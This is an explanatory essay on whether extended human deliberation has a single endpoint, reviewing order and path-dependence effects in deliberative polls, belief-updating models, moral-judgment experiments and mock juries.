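# Path dependence and order effects in extended human deliberation

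## What would it mean for deliberation to have a single endpoint?

Deliberation is discussion in which people weigh arguments and evidence for and against competing options. Juries and committees do it routinely, and since the 1970s political scientists and governments have also organised it for ordinary citizens, usually chosen by lot. The organisers often want to know what the public would think about an issue if people had time to study it. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, in *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, describes the changes of opinion at its events as "the conclusions the public would reach" with more information and engagement.

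That description assumes there is one set of conclusions to reach. Suppose organisers draw two groups at random from the same town and ask both whether the local airport should expand. Both groups get the same briefing and hear from the same experts, but one hears about jobs first and the other hears about noise first. If the arguments and the participants' values determine the outcome, the groups should agree at the end, apart from chance differences in who was selected. If the first argument affects how people interpret the rest, the groups may disagree, and then there are at least two answers to what the town would conclude.

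*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, describes something close to this. Over a weekend in March 2002, residents of the New Haven area in Connecticut discussed two local issues: how much service the airport should offer, and whether towns should share the tax revenue from new commercial development. Of 1,032 people interviewed, 133 came. The researchers split them at random into sixteen small groups. Eight groups discussed the airport on Saturday morning and taxes in the afternoon, the other eight did the reverse, and on Sunday everyone returned to both issues. The researchers varied the order of topics, not of arguments within a topic, and they mainly wanted to separate the effect of the formal discussion from that of everything around it. Still, by Sunday lunchtime both halves had discussed the same issues, having started in different orders.

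### How the two main formats run

The New Haven weekend was a deliberative poll, a format that the political scientist James Fishkin devised in 1988. The organisers first interview a random sample of the public about their opinions, then invite them to a weekend event and send them a briefing with the main arguments for and against each proposal. They assign people at random to small groups, each with a facilitator who keeps the talk civil and tries to get every argument in the briefing considered. The groups prepare questions and put them to a panel of experts or politicians who disagree with one another, in a plenary session. At the end everyone answers the original questionnaire again. The participants do not have to agree on anything, and Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, note that the organisers discourage even a show of hands during the event.

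*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports on America in One Room, a large recent deliberative poll. The event brought 523 registered voters to a Dallas hotel from a Thursday afternoon to a Sunday lunchtime in September 2019. Participants alternated between small-group and plenary sessions of 90 minutes each, and stayed in the same group of about thirteen throughout. Most deliberative polls are smaller. *Models of representative deliberative processes*, Česnulaitytė's chapter for the OECD, gives averages of 226 people and 1.6 days as of 2020. Those averages cover only the handful of polls that public authorities commissioned, while the Stanford lab counts more than 150 polls in all.

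Members of a citizens' assembly do far more. British Columbia held the first such assembly in 2004, on electoral reform. In Česnulaitytė's data, the average assembly had 90 members who met for 18.8 days over 47 weeks, but these averages are based on only six assemblies. Members start with a learning phase, in which they hear and question experts, interest groups and people the policy would affect. They often also read submissions from the wider public. Then they discuss the options and trade-offs with trained facilitators, draft recommendations together and vote on them, usually by majority. The final report goes to the government, often with a minority report attached.

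Many events called assemblies are shorter than this. Chwalisz, also writing for the OECD, puts the average across all formats at 3.7 meeting days over 6.6 weeks. The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* recommends at least four full days when the aim is to produce informed recommendations.

A deliberative poll produces a set of individual opinions, whereas an assembly produces a joint text by voting, so procedure can shape an assembly's result at more points. The organisers of a poll also fix its materials in advance, while assembly members can ask for more information or different experts as they go. What an assembly hears in March may affect whom it invites in May, so two assemblies could start from identical briefings and finish having read quite different things.

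### Endpoints and paths

An endpoint is the opinion or decision that a person or group holds when deliberation stops. It might be a person's answer on a questionnaire, or a group's average answer or vote. Path dependence means that the endpoint varies with the route taken while the available arguments and evidence stay the same. If only one of two groups had access to a crucial noise study, that difference could explain their disagreement without path dependence. An order effect is path dependence caused by the sequence of arguments, cases, topics or speakers. Routes can also differ in other ways, such as who facilitates or who takes part.

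Outside the study of deliberation, "path dependence" has often meant little more than that history matters. To make the term more precise, Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, reserves it for processes in which the order of events can matter, and coins "phat dependence" for those in which it matters what happened but not when. This distinction carries over well to deliberation. If every personal story told in a group shifts the average opinion by a fixed amount, the endpoint depends on which stories are told but not on their order. Page would call this phat dependence. In the terms used here, it is path dependence without an order effect.

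Page also distinguishes outcomes that depend on history from long-run equilibria that depend on it. In the westward expansion of the United States, which region filled up in 1852 depended on where people had moved in the previous three years, but the eventual settlement of the West may not have depended on those moves. Deliberation could work the same way. Two groups might disagree with each other on Saturday, disagree a little less on Sunday, and agree after another month of discussion. An endpoint is only where discussion stopped, so a gap between two endpoints shows that the path mattered over that length of discussion, but not that the gap would last indefinitely.

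Page also allows that history may change the odds of an outcome without fixing it. Two groups of real people are unlikely to produce identical averages anyway. "A single endpoint" is therefore more sensibly taken to mean that the spread of likely endpoints is the same whichever route a group takes.

### Agreement, durability and correctness

Agreement within a group is weak evidence that other groups would agree with it. Two groups of thirteen might each start out split seven to six between total support for a plan and total opposition, then talk until one is unanimously for it and the other unanimously against. To the members of each group, discussion seems to have found the answer. Luskin and colleagues measure this convergence as the standard deviation of a group's opinions before discussion minus the standard deviation after. On their scale from 0 to 1, the highest possible value is 0.5,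 and both groups would score just under it. The measure does not show whether the two groups ended on the same side, and was not meant to. Two groups can also finish with the same average opinion and the same internal split, so that they match as groups even though the members of each still disagree.

Whether an endpoint lasts is a separate question. At America in One Room, Fishkin and colleagues combined each participant's answers on the 26 proposals that most sharply divided the parties into one left-right score. The scores moved considerably over the weekend, but ten months later they had moved most of the way back, and compared with a control group there appeared to be no lasting effect on policy views. The researchers argue that this does no harm to public consultation, which seeks people's judgment while the issues are fresh, before memories fade and people return to their usual news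 and friends. That seems right if the purpose is to advise a government, but it is less reassuring for anyone who hopes that an endpoint reveals something settled about the person. Even a lasting endpoint may depend on the path, since a person can keep for life an opinion they formed through an accident of timing.

Agreement between groups also does not make an endpoint correct. A hundred groups could converge on the same mistake because the same briefing misled them all. Someone can eventually check the answer to a factual question, but moral questions often have no agreed standard to check against, which is one reason people are tempted to use convergence instead.

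### What a test has to look like

In 2017 the South Korean government convened 471 citizens for three days to decide whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. They recommended resuming, and the government did so. Nobody knows whether a second group of 471 would have recommended the same thing. Surveys before and after such an event can show that opinions changed, and a control group can show that the event caused the change, but neither can show where a second deliberation would have ended.

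To test whether a deliberation has a single endpoint, researchers have to run it several times, randomly vary one feature, such as the order of arguments or the facilitator, and compare the endpoints. The variation has to be random because groups that chose their own order would probably differ in other ways too. Researchers then have to estimate how large a difference between endpoints chance alone would produce.

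Small groups drawn at random from the same population can differ widely in their average opinion before anyone has spoken. DemocracySpot's *Reflections on the representativeness of citizens’ assemblies and similar innovations* (2023) lists sample size and sampling error among the main challenges of choosing such bodies by lot. Suppose opinions in a town vary on a scale from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 3. The difference between the averages of two random groups of thirteen then has a standard deviation of 3 × √(2/13), or about 1.2 points, so a gap of two points would be unremarkable. For two random groups of 226, the standard deviation falls to about 0.3.

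Conversation adds a second source of chance. Members of a group all hear the same joke, the same moving story and the same bad argument, so their final opinions are not independent of one another. For this purpose New Haven supplied sixteen observations, not 133. Let σ be the spread of individual opinions within a group, n the number of people in each group, J the number of groups that follow each order, and τ the extra spread between groups that discussion itself creates. The standard error of the gap between the two orders is then

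√( 2(τ² + σ²/n) / J ).

With eight people to a group, eight groups to each order, and a standard deviation within groups (σ) of 3 points, the standard error of the difference between the two orders is 0.53 points if the standard deviation between groups (τ) is zero and 0.73 if τ is one point. With τ at one point, the study would miss a one-point order effect more often than not. A study of this size that finds no difference has therefore not shown that order is harmless, and it should report how large an effect its data cannot rule out.

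A researcher can also judge the gap without assuming any particular distribution. Sixteen groups divide into two sets of eight in 12,870 ways, and the researcher can compute the gap for every one of them. If the real gap exceeds 95 per cent of the others, luck is a poor explanation. A design like New Haven's still has a weakness, because groups that followed the same order would have shared their plenary sessions. A single very good or very bad expert could therefore sway eight groups at once, and the resulting gap would look like an effect of topic order.

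The quantity τ matters in its own right. If groups with randomly chosen members, the same briefing and the same order still end further apart than sampling can explain, then some difference between their sessions led them to different endpoints, even if nobody varied it on purpose. A study could therefore find no order effect and still find plenty of path dependence, provided that it measures the scatter among identically treated groups as well as the gap between treatments.

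### The full-consideration attitude

Much of the research on deliberative polls relies on an assumption that these tests challenge. Luskin and colleagues posit that for every person and every issue there is a "full-consideration attitude", which the person would hold with unlimited information and reflection. They take it as an axiom that this attitude best fits the person's values and interests. They write it A*, and define the appropriateness of the person's actual attitude A as 1 − |A − A*|, so that a perfect match scores 1. They acknowledge that nobody ever knows A*, but say that they need only posit its existence.

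The idea lets them distinguish discussion that refines opinion from discussion that distorts it. Weighing the merits should move people toward A*, while wanting approval or deferring to confident speakers may move people away from it. They then look for group-level signs of this social pressure in 21 deliberative polls and find only faint ones.

But A* varies only with the person and the issue, not with the route her deliberation takes. Suppose that unlimited reflection would take a resident of the airport town to 0.8 if she began with jobs and to 0.4 if she began with noise. If her present attitude is 0.8, its appropriateness could be either 1 or 0.6, and the definition gives no way to choose between them. The claim that discussion brought her closer to her full-consideration attitude then has no clear meaning. Positing one A* for each person assumes that reflection, taken far enough, is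 not path dependent, which is what we are trying to find out.

One reply is that her values and interests determine A* whatever the route, but this works only if deliberation doesn't change them. Farrar and colleagues, including Luskin and Fishkin, suggest that participants may redefine their interests or re-weight their values as they deliberate. If those changes can depend on the route, her values and interests don't determine A* independently of it.

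A better reply is that with unlimited time the resident would go over every argument in every order, so where she began would gradually stop mattering. In Page's terms, outcomes would depend on history but the equilibrium would not. This may well be true, but it is a claim about how people change their minds, and it can't be made true by definition. A more modest repair would let A* be a range. Little is lost if the range is narrow, but if it spans the midpoint of the scale, there is no fact about which side she would favour. None of this affects the measurements that Luskin and colleagues made, because they use only opinions before and after discussion. However, the further conclusion that deliberation refines the public will does depend on A*.

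Some philosophers rely even more heavily on the same idea, defining what a person really values as whatever that person would endorse after reflection under ideal conditions. If such reflection can lead from the same starting values and evidence to different conclusions, depending on the route it takes, these philosophers must either justify one route over the others or accept that a person's real values are partly indeterminate.

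## Does the order of arguments change what a person concludes?

In a real meeting, the effect of the order of arguments is hard to separate from everything else that happens. It is easier to study one person who hears some arguments in one order or the other and then gives an opinion. According to probability theory, the order should make no difference in this case, and psychologists have spent about a century measuring how far people depart from that standard.

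### Order under Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule defines how a reasoner should revise the probability of a hypothesis after learning a piece of evidence. In the rule's simplest form, she multiplies her old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a resident of the airport town starts with even odds that expansion would leave the town better off, and reads a jobs study with a likelihood ratio of 4 and a noise study with a ratio of ½. Her odds go from 1 to 4 to 2 if she reads the jobs study first, and from 1 to ½ to 2 if she reads the noise study first. Either way, she ends at two to one, or 67 per cent, because the order of multiplication doesn't change the product.

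The result holds even if the studies are not independent. If both rely on the same traffic forecast, she has to calculate the second ratio given the study she has already read, but the two ratios still multiply to the ratio for the pair. The result does require that the order itself carries no information. If she knows that the organisers always put the best study first, she should count that as further evidence.

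Many philosophers think that any account of reasonable belief, whether or not it uses probabilities, should treat the order in which a person acquired her evidence as irrelevant. Kelly (2008), in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, calls this the Commutativity of Evidence Principle and applies it to the extent that reasonable belief depends on a person's total evidence.

Bayes' rule in this form assumes that she becomes certain of what she has learned. Often she only becomes more confident of it, and for such cases the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed another rule in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Let E be the claim that expansion would bring more night flights, and H the claim that it would harm the town's health. If listening to an expert changes her probability for E to q, Jeffrey's rule sets

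P_new(H) = q × P(H given E) + (1 − q) × P(H given not-E).

Suppose a person gives hypothesis H a probability of 0.9 if there are more night flights (E) and 0.2 if there are not. One expert leaves her 80 per cent confident of E, and another leaves her 30 per cent confident. Her probability for H ends at 0.41 if the more doubtful expert speaks last and at 0.76 if that expert speaks first. Each input to the updating rule is a final probability for E, so the later input replaces the earlier one.

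As Kelly notes, critics often count this against Jeffrey's rule, while the philosopher Marc Lange denies that the rule violates the principle at all. The dispute is about what counts as having the same experiences in a different order. A talk that raises her confidence from 50 to 80 per cent is less persuasive than one that raises it from 30 to 80, so swapping the two percentages is not the same as hearing the same two talks in reverse. One remedy is to describe each talk by how much it multiplies the odds of E. If she starts at even odds, and one expert multiplies them by 4 and the other by 3/7, she ends at 63 per cent for E, and so at 0.64 for H, whichever expert she hears first.

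Even when the evidence is uncertain, therefore, the order of arguments does not affect the conclusion, provided that each argument has the same strength wherever it comes in the sequence. This condition is doubtful for real people, because they are not given likelihood ratios and have to judge each argument's strength with the earlier arguments already in mind.

### Primacy, recency and delay

Carl Hovland and his colleagues collected much of the early evidence in *The Order of Presentation in Persuasion* (1957). In one experiment there, Abraham Luchins gave people two paragraphs about a boy called Jim, one making him seem outgoing and the other shy. Of those who read the outgoing paragraph first, 78 per cent called Jim friendly, against 18 per cent of those who read it second. This is a very large primacy effect, meaning that the first item had more influence than its content warranted.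 But when Luchins had people do unrelated work between the paragraphs, the effect tended to reverse. Hovland and Wallace Mandell repeated an older study that had seemed to establish a general "law of primacy" in persuasion, and did not find consistent primacy.

Norman Miller and Donald Campbell (1959), in *Recency and Primacy in Persuasion as a Function of the Timing of Speeches and Measurements*, helped explain why the results varied. They rearranged the transcript of a damages suit over a faulty vaporizer into one block for the plaintiff and one for the defence. Participants got the blocks either back to back or a week apart, and gave their opinion either straight after the second block or a week later. The second block had the advantage (recency) when a week separated the blocks and people answered at once. The first block had the advantage (primacy) when the blocks came together and people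 answered a week later. With no delay at either point, or a week at both, order had no clear effect.

Miller and Campbell explained these effects by forgetting, which is fast at first and then slow. If people hear the defence's case a week after the plaintiff's and judge immediately, the plaintiff's case has lost most of its influence while the defence's is fresh. If both cases are a week old, they have faded about equally, and any advantage of having come first can show. On this account, the same two arguments could produce opposite order effects in a deliberative poll, depending on how the organisers space the sessions and when they hand out the final questionnaire.

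### The belief-adjustment model

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn (1992), in *Order Effects in Belief Updating*, proposed a model in which order matters even if nobody forgets anything. A person holds a belief S between 0 and 1 and adjusts it after each piece of evidence, whose strength s lies between −1 and +1. In the simplest version, where people are fully sensitive to evidence in both directions, the rules are

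- for negative evidence, S_new = S + S × s
- for positive evidence, S_new = S + (1 − S) × s.

Negative evidence lowers a belief in proportion to how strong it already is, and positive evidence raises it in proportion to how far it is from certainty. In *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues call the belief a person holds when new information arrives the "anchor", and write that the same disconfirming item reduces a larger anchor more.

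Suppose someone starts at 0.5 and hears an argument of strength +0.6, followed by one of −0.6. The first moves her 0.6 of the way to 1, which takes her to 0.8. The second then moves her 0.6 of the way to 0, which takes her to 0.32. If she hears them in the reverse order, she drops to 0.2 and then rises to 0.68. The same two arguments leave her on opposite sides of the midpoint because the earlier one gives the later one more room to move her.

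In general, if the favourable argument has strength p and the unfavourable one strength −n, the two orders lead to final beliefs that differ by p × n, whatever the starting belief. In the example, the gap between 0.32 and 0.68 is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. With strengths of 0.2 and −0.2, the gap would be only 0.04. The model therefore implies that order matters mainly when both sides have strong arguments, which are the cases people usually think worth deliberating about.

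If all the evidence points the same way, the order effect disappears. Each favourable argument multiplies the remaining doubt, 1 − S, by a fixed fraction, and each unfavourable one multiplies S by a fixed fraction, so order makes no difference, just as under Bayes' rule. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applies this prediction to auditors, who collect evidence about a company's accounts piece by piece, and reports a recency effect. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) describes a fuller test. Recency appeared when the evidence conflicted, and it was larger when the conflicting items were further apart in value, which fits the p × n result. It persisted even after participants were trained in the task.

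Hogarth and Einhorn's prediction of recency applies most clearly when people revise their opinion after every item. Someone who waits until the end of a short, simple series may instead anchor on the first item and adjust once for all the rest, which produces primacy.

In the simple version of the model, repeating the arguments does not remove the order effect. If the resident keeps hearing the +0.6 and −0.6 arguments in alternation, her original belief soon stops mattering, but she ends up swinging between about 0.71 after each favourable argument and 0.29 after each unfavourable one, so her conclusion depends on when she stops listening. This is surely too mechanical, since people do not react to an argument on the tenth hearing as they did on the first. Still, it shows that repetition would remove order effects only if she also stopped treating each repeated argument as new evidence.

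### Competing messages days apart

In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied order effects in political opinion. In one of their two experiments, about 1,300 Americans read statements about the USA Patriot Act, the surveillance law passed after the attacks of September 2001. Some statements stressed protection against terrorism and others the threat to civil liberties. Some participants read both sides in the same session, while others read one side in the first session and the opposing side about ten days later.

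When the opposing messages came together, they cancelled out. When they came days apart, most people gave more weight to the latest message, as Miller and Campbell's account of forgetting would suggest. Chong and Druckman also asked some participants to rate how far each statement raised or lowered their support for the law, which made them form an opinion as they read. They asked others to rate how dynamic the wording was. But those who formed opinions as they read held on to them, and gave more weight to the earlier messages.

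The people who thought harder about the issue therefore still showed an order effect, but a different one. Chong and Druckman report a similar pattern in a later experiment in *Counter-Framing Effects*, where people motivated to form strong opinions from the first messages tended to defend those opinions against opposing messages. A citizens' assembly spreads its hearings over months and encourages its members to evaluate what they hear, so primacy may be the greater danger there. That is an extrapolation, though, because participants in these experiments read short statements by themselves and couldn't question anyone.

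### Moral philosophers and the runaway boxcar

If training in argument protects people from order effects, professional philosophers should be less prone to them. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested philosophers on versions of the trolley problem. In the Switch case, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In the Push case, the bystander can save the five only by pushing someone into the boxcar's path. Most people judge Push to be worse. But people who see Push first tend to condemn both actions, while people who see Switch first tend to accept Switch and still condemn Push.

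Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found order effects of similar size in philosophers and in two comparison groups. For *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), they ran a larger study designed to give expertise its best chance of reducing these effects. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated Switch and one other case from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The other case was Push for half of them and Drop for the rest. In Drop, the bystander pulls a lever to drop a person into the boxcar's path.

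On average, people rated Switch 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, moving it from the good side of the midpoint to the bad side. Push and Drop moved less, by 0.3 and 0.5 points. When Switch came first, 24 per cent of people gave Push and Switch the same rating, compared with 45 per cent when Push came first. Philosophers showed about the same order effects as the other academics. The effect was no smaller among professors who specialised in ethics than among other philosophers, nor was it smaller among philosophers who said they already had stable opinions on the problem.

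Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked half the participants to reflect. The instructions told them to consider arguments for and against their first reaction, and to think about how they would respond to variants of the case or to different descriptions of it. A 15-second delay preceded each question, and participants could take as long as they liked. They took about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case against 49. They also rated the two cases equally less often (39 per cent, against 54 per cent of the others). But order affected their ratings just as much. The study was large enough that it would very probably have detected even a modest reduction in the effect.

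The experiment is good evidence that a brief pause and a general instruction to think do not remove order effects. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of a weekend of discussion, because participants had only a minute and a half to reflect on a moral problem, and nobody challenged them or offered them a new argument.

It is also hard to call these ratings path dependent, because only people who rate Switch second have already seen Push in the questionnaire, so the two groups are responding to different material. A better test is a question that everyone answers after seeing all the cases. The researchers included one about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it. This doctrine is the usual defence of treating Push and Switch differently.

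Schwitzgebel (2012) recounts in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* that, in the 2012 study, 62 per cent of philosophers who saw Switch before Push endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 per cent of those who saw Push first. The gap was larger when the researchers also varied the order of a second pair of cases, about whether a reckless act is worse when it happens to cause harm. When both pairs were in the order that encouraged people to draw distinctions, 70 per cent endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28 per cent when both were in the opposite order. Schwitzgebel thinks the order influenced some philosophers' judgments of the cases, and that they then chose a principle to fit those judgments.

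A 2015 study did not replicate this result. Endorsement was 59 per cent among philosophers who saw Switch first and 62 per cent among the rest, and the confidence interval excluded a gap as large as the earlier study's 16 points. Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that the new questionnaire dropped some of the earlier cases and placed choices about a disease and a nuclear accident between the boxcar cases and the question about the doctrine. Only 66 philosophers answered under conditions close to the original, too few to settle the matter. So there is strong evidence that order affects judgments of particular cases, but mixed evidence that it affects the principles people hold after seeing all the cases.

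### How large and how general are the effects?

An order effect can be statistically clear and still leave most people's conclusions unchanged. In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2016) suggests measuring the chance that a person would have given a different verdict had the order been different. Her example is an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron about a man who lies to sell a defective car. When participants considered a stranger as the buyer first and a friend last, 88 per cent judged the lie to the friend to be worse. In the reverse order, 66 per cent did. From the difference, Demaree-Cotton infers a 22 per cent chance that order determined a given person's verdict, and a 78 per cent chance that it did not. The same subtraction can be applied to the results for the philosophers and their comparison groups.

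| Judgment | One order | Other order | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying to a friend is worse (Demaree-Cotton) | 88% | 66% | 22 |
| Push and Switch equally bad, all participants, 2015 (Schwitzgebel and Cushman) | 45% | 24% | 21 |
| Drop and Switch equally bad, all participants, 2015 (Schwitzgebel and Cushman) | 70% | 46% | 24 |
| Double effect, philosophers, one pair varied, 2012 (Schwitzgebel) | 62% | 46% | 16 |
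| Double effect, philosophers, two pairs varied, 2012 (Schwitzgebel) | 70% | 28% | 42 |
| Double effect, philosophers, 2015 (Schwitzgebel and Cushman) | 59% | 62% | 3 |

These gaps are minimums, because people who would change their minds in opposite directions cancel out. If reversing the order moved 30 per cent of people one way and 8 per cent the other, the gap would still be 22 points, although 38 per cent had changed their verdict. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that comparing separate groups cannot properly show how far framing changes individual judgments, so they tested the same people under different framings. Andow adds in *Reliable but not home free?* that a person may keep the same verdict but hold it more or less strongly. Such shifts matter for deliberative polls, which report average positions on a scale as well as the numbers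 for and against.

Order also affects some cases more than others. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues from earlier research that order changes judgments only of actions people normally accept, and only when they come immediately after an action people reject. That fits the large shift in Switch, but not the smaller shifts in Push and Drop. If this pattern roughly holds, organisers could predict which topics are vulnerable to order effects, and might separate a shocking example from a milder one with other material.

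No comparable meta-analysis covers the order of moral cases, but one covers their wording. McDonald and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that tested whether describing the same moral choice in positive or negative terms changes people's judgment of it. The average effect in comparisons between groups was 0.50 standard deviations, which fell to 0.22 after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. If the same tendency affects studies of order, their published effects are probably too large as well.

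In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested moral philosophers and laypeople for five other framing effects in a preregistered experiment. Only one of the five was significant among the philosophers by the usual statistical standard. In that case, participants chose between a safe and a risky response to a disaster, with the outcomes described as either lives saved or deaths. Expertise might protect people from some irrelevant influences and not others, but Horvath and Wiegmann see no way to tell which without empirical research. They did not vary order here, and they regard Schwitzgebel and Cushman's findings on order as confirmed by later work.

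### Unequal scrutiny

Order effects can arise without forgetting or bad arithmetic. Kelly starts from experiments in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same mixed set of studies on whether it deters murder, and ended up further apart in their views. People tend to study unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence rather than ignore it, and many of the flaws they find in it are real.

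Suppose someone already believes that the death penalty deters murder. She learns that a state with the penalty has a lower murder rate than its neighbour, as she expected, and thinks no more about it. When a later study points the other way, she looks for another explanation and perhaps finds a good one, such as a difference in how the two states record murders. Kelly argues that she is then right to give the later study less weight, because how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis depends on which plausible alternatives a person knows of. If she had read the studies in the reverse order, she would have looked for alternative explanations of the one that supports deterrence.

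Suppose a reader starts at even odds on deterrence and sees one study for it and one against. Each result looks four times as probable under the view it supports as under the other, and close examination would halve either likelihood ratio. If she reads the favourable study first, she multiplies her odds by 4 and then divides them by only 2, because she has examined the unfavourable one. She ends at two to one in favour of deterrence, whereas the reverse order would leave her at two to one against. She applies Bayes' rule correctly to the ratios she has, but the order determined which ratio she examined. This is a primacy effect, the opposite of what the simple belief-adjustment model implies, and it should be strongest in people who examine evidence closely, as it was in Chong and Druckman's experiments.

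Kelly argues that she has not broken the Commutativity of Evidence Principle, because the principle holds for evidence in a broad sense. In the narrow sense, evidence means data, and she has the same data in either order, but in the broad sense it includes everything she knows that affects what she is justified in believing. That includes the alternative explanations she has thought of, which differ with the order, so she can be reasonable in either case. Kelly grants that there is an "undeniable element of path-dependence" in how she came to have that evidence. This seems right as a defence of her, but it does little to help anyone who wants to know what the evidence supports, since two reasonable people can read the same briefing and reach opposite conclusions.

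Kelly thinks that someone who knows about this mechanism should correct for it. He argues that her total evidence is probably skewed toward whatever she believed first, so she should be less confident of her long-held views, especially those she first adopted for poor reasons. He compares her to someone whose only informant about a man called Leopold passes on the bad news and withholds the good. That person can reasonably think badly of Leopold until she learns what the informant is doing, but she should then adjust her opinion.

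She knows the direction of the skew but not its size. If she were sure that examining the favourable study would have halved its force too, she could return to even odds. But that study may have had no flaw to find, and then the correction would be a mistake. Lowering her confidence by some average amount would bring her closer to someone who had seen the studies in the other order, but it would not give either of them the explanations that only the other had thought of.

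Knowing about a bias may also help less than Kelly hopes. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, philosophers who said they were familiar with framing effects were no less susceptible to them. A reader of Schwitzgebel's blog proposed telling philosophers about the order effect and letting them reconsider. Schwitzgebel replied that this could plausibly shrink the effect, but might also enlarge it by making the philosophers more eager to be consistent.

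A more direct remedy is to go back to the evidence she accepted easily and look for flaws in it as hard as she did in the rest. This takes time, and Kelly does not think people are generally obliged to spend it, any more than scientists are obliged to seek new explanations for results their theories already explain well. The search is also hard to do alone, because she has to look for objections she does not expect to exist. Someone who heard the arguments in the other order may already have found them.

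## Does it matter which topic comes first, or who speaks first?

Most experiments on argument order tested people reading alone. A group also has to order the topics on its agenda, and somebody has to speak first. The New Haven deliberative poll of 2002 is useful here because the researchers randomly assigned which topic each group discussed first.

### The agenda in New Haven

Half of the sixteen small groups discussed the airport first and half discussed tax sharing first, and everyone returned to both topics on Sunday. To isolate the effect of the formal discussion, Farrar and colleagues repeated the questionnaire on Saturday between the two topics. At that point each half had discussed only one issue, so each could serve as a control group for the other.

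Participants rated each option from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree), and the researchers subtracted one rating from another to get scores between −1 and +1. The airport score is the rating for expanding the service minus the rating for ending it. For taxes, the researchers averaged the ratings of two intermediate options, state incentives to share and a voluntary agreement among towns. One tax score compares this average with the rating for local control, and the other compares it with the rating for mandatory sharing.

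On taxes, the formal discussion clearly mattered. By the Saturday questionnaire, the half that had just discussed taxes had moved 0.313 toward sharing and away from local control, while the other half had hardly moved. The other half then caught up, moving 0.318 by the end of the weekend. The gap between the two halves shrank from 0.246 on Saturday to 0.018 on Sunday, which is consistent with both topic orders leading to the same final views.

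The other scores are harder to interpret. The table covers the 132 people whom Farrar and colleagues analysed, 64 of whom discussed the airport first.

| Score | Airport first, start to end | Taxes first, start to end | Difference between the two changes (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary or incentivised sharing over local control | −0.074 to 0.232 | −0.153 to 0.250 | 0.10 (0.09) |
| Voluntary or incentivised sharing over mandatory sharing | 0.172 to 0.432 | 0.160 to 0.342 | 0.08 (0.07) |
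| Expanding the airport over ending its service | 0.500 to 0.336 | 0.577 to 0.526 | 0.11 (0.11) |

Farrar and colleagues report no test of the final gaps. The last column adjusts for the different starting points, and its standard errors are calculated from the ones they report for each half's change. On the airport, the halves ended 0.19 apart, but they were already 0.08 apart before anyone met. Their changes differ by only about one standard error, which could easily be due to chance.

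That is weak evidence that order made no difference. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the order effect on the airport runs from about −0.10 to 0.32. The whole sample moved only 0.106 on this score between the first interview and the last, so the data can't rule out an order effect three times as large as the average effect of taking part. If the published standard errors were calculated as though participants were independent, the true uncertainty is larger, because they talked in only sixteen groups.

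There is some reason to think the airport gap was chance. The region's main newspaper had run 74 articles on airport expansion in the previous year and had mentioned revenue sharing seven times. Farrar and colleagues presume that opinions on the airport were therefore more firmly held. If so, an order effect should have been easier to produce on taxes than on the airport. They also suggest that discussing taxes may prepare people better for the airport than the reverse, and that discussing both issues on Sunday may have changed the effect of the earlier order. Their data can't separate these explanations.

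The order of topics didn't change which options participants preferred. By the end, voluntary sharing would have beaten each of the other tax options in a head-to-head vote in either half of the sample, and both halves still preferred expanding the airport to ending its service. The order may have had more effect on what people learned. Those who discussed taxes first answered 67 per cent of the factual questions about revenue sharing correctly at the end, against 52 per cent for the others, although they had started slightly behind. There were only two such questions, so this is weak evidence that groups learn more about topics they discuss while they are fresh.

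### The first answer and the first votes

In Anderson and Kilduff's *Why do dominant personalities attain influence in face-to-face groups?* (2009), groups of four students solved maths problems from a business-school admission test. On 94 per cent of the problems, the group's final answer was the first one anyone proposed. The students also thought that those who spoke most were the most able. But the groups' leaders had the same average score as everyone else on the SAT, a university admission test, according to Scientific American's *Confidence Wins over Smarts*. Anderson's explanation was that dominant people "jumped in first and nobody questioned what they said".

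The 94 per cent figure is weaker evidence of an order effect than it seems. The students who answered first were not chosen at random, and a student who has solved a problem will usually speak before one who is still working on it. Many of the first answers were probably right, and a group that thinks it has solved a problem has no reason to propose a second answer. To measure the effect of coming first, researchers would have to compare how the same answer fares when offered first and when offered later.

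The psychologist James Davis and his colleagues ran two studies of mock juries, *Effects of Straw Polls on Group Decision Making* (1988) and *Some Social Mechanics of Group Decision Making* (1989). They had members of six-person juries declare their votes one at a time, in an order that grouped together jurors who leaned the same way. A run of votes for one verdict could pull later jurors toward it, including some who had leaned the other way.

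Even a modest influence from earlier votes can change the outcome when a jury is evenly divided. Suppose three jurors favour conviction and three favour acquittal, and a juror who hears three votes in a row against her own view switches one time in four. If those who favour conviction vote first, the fourth juror has a one-in-four chance of joining them and turning a tie into a majority for conviction. If those who favour acquittal vote first, acquittal has the same advantage.

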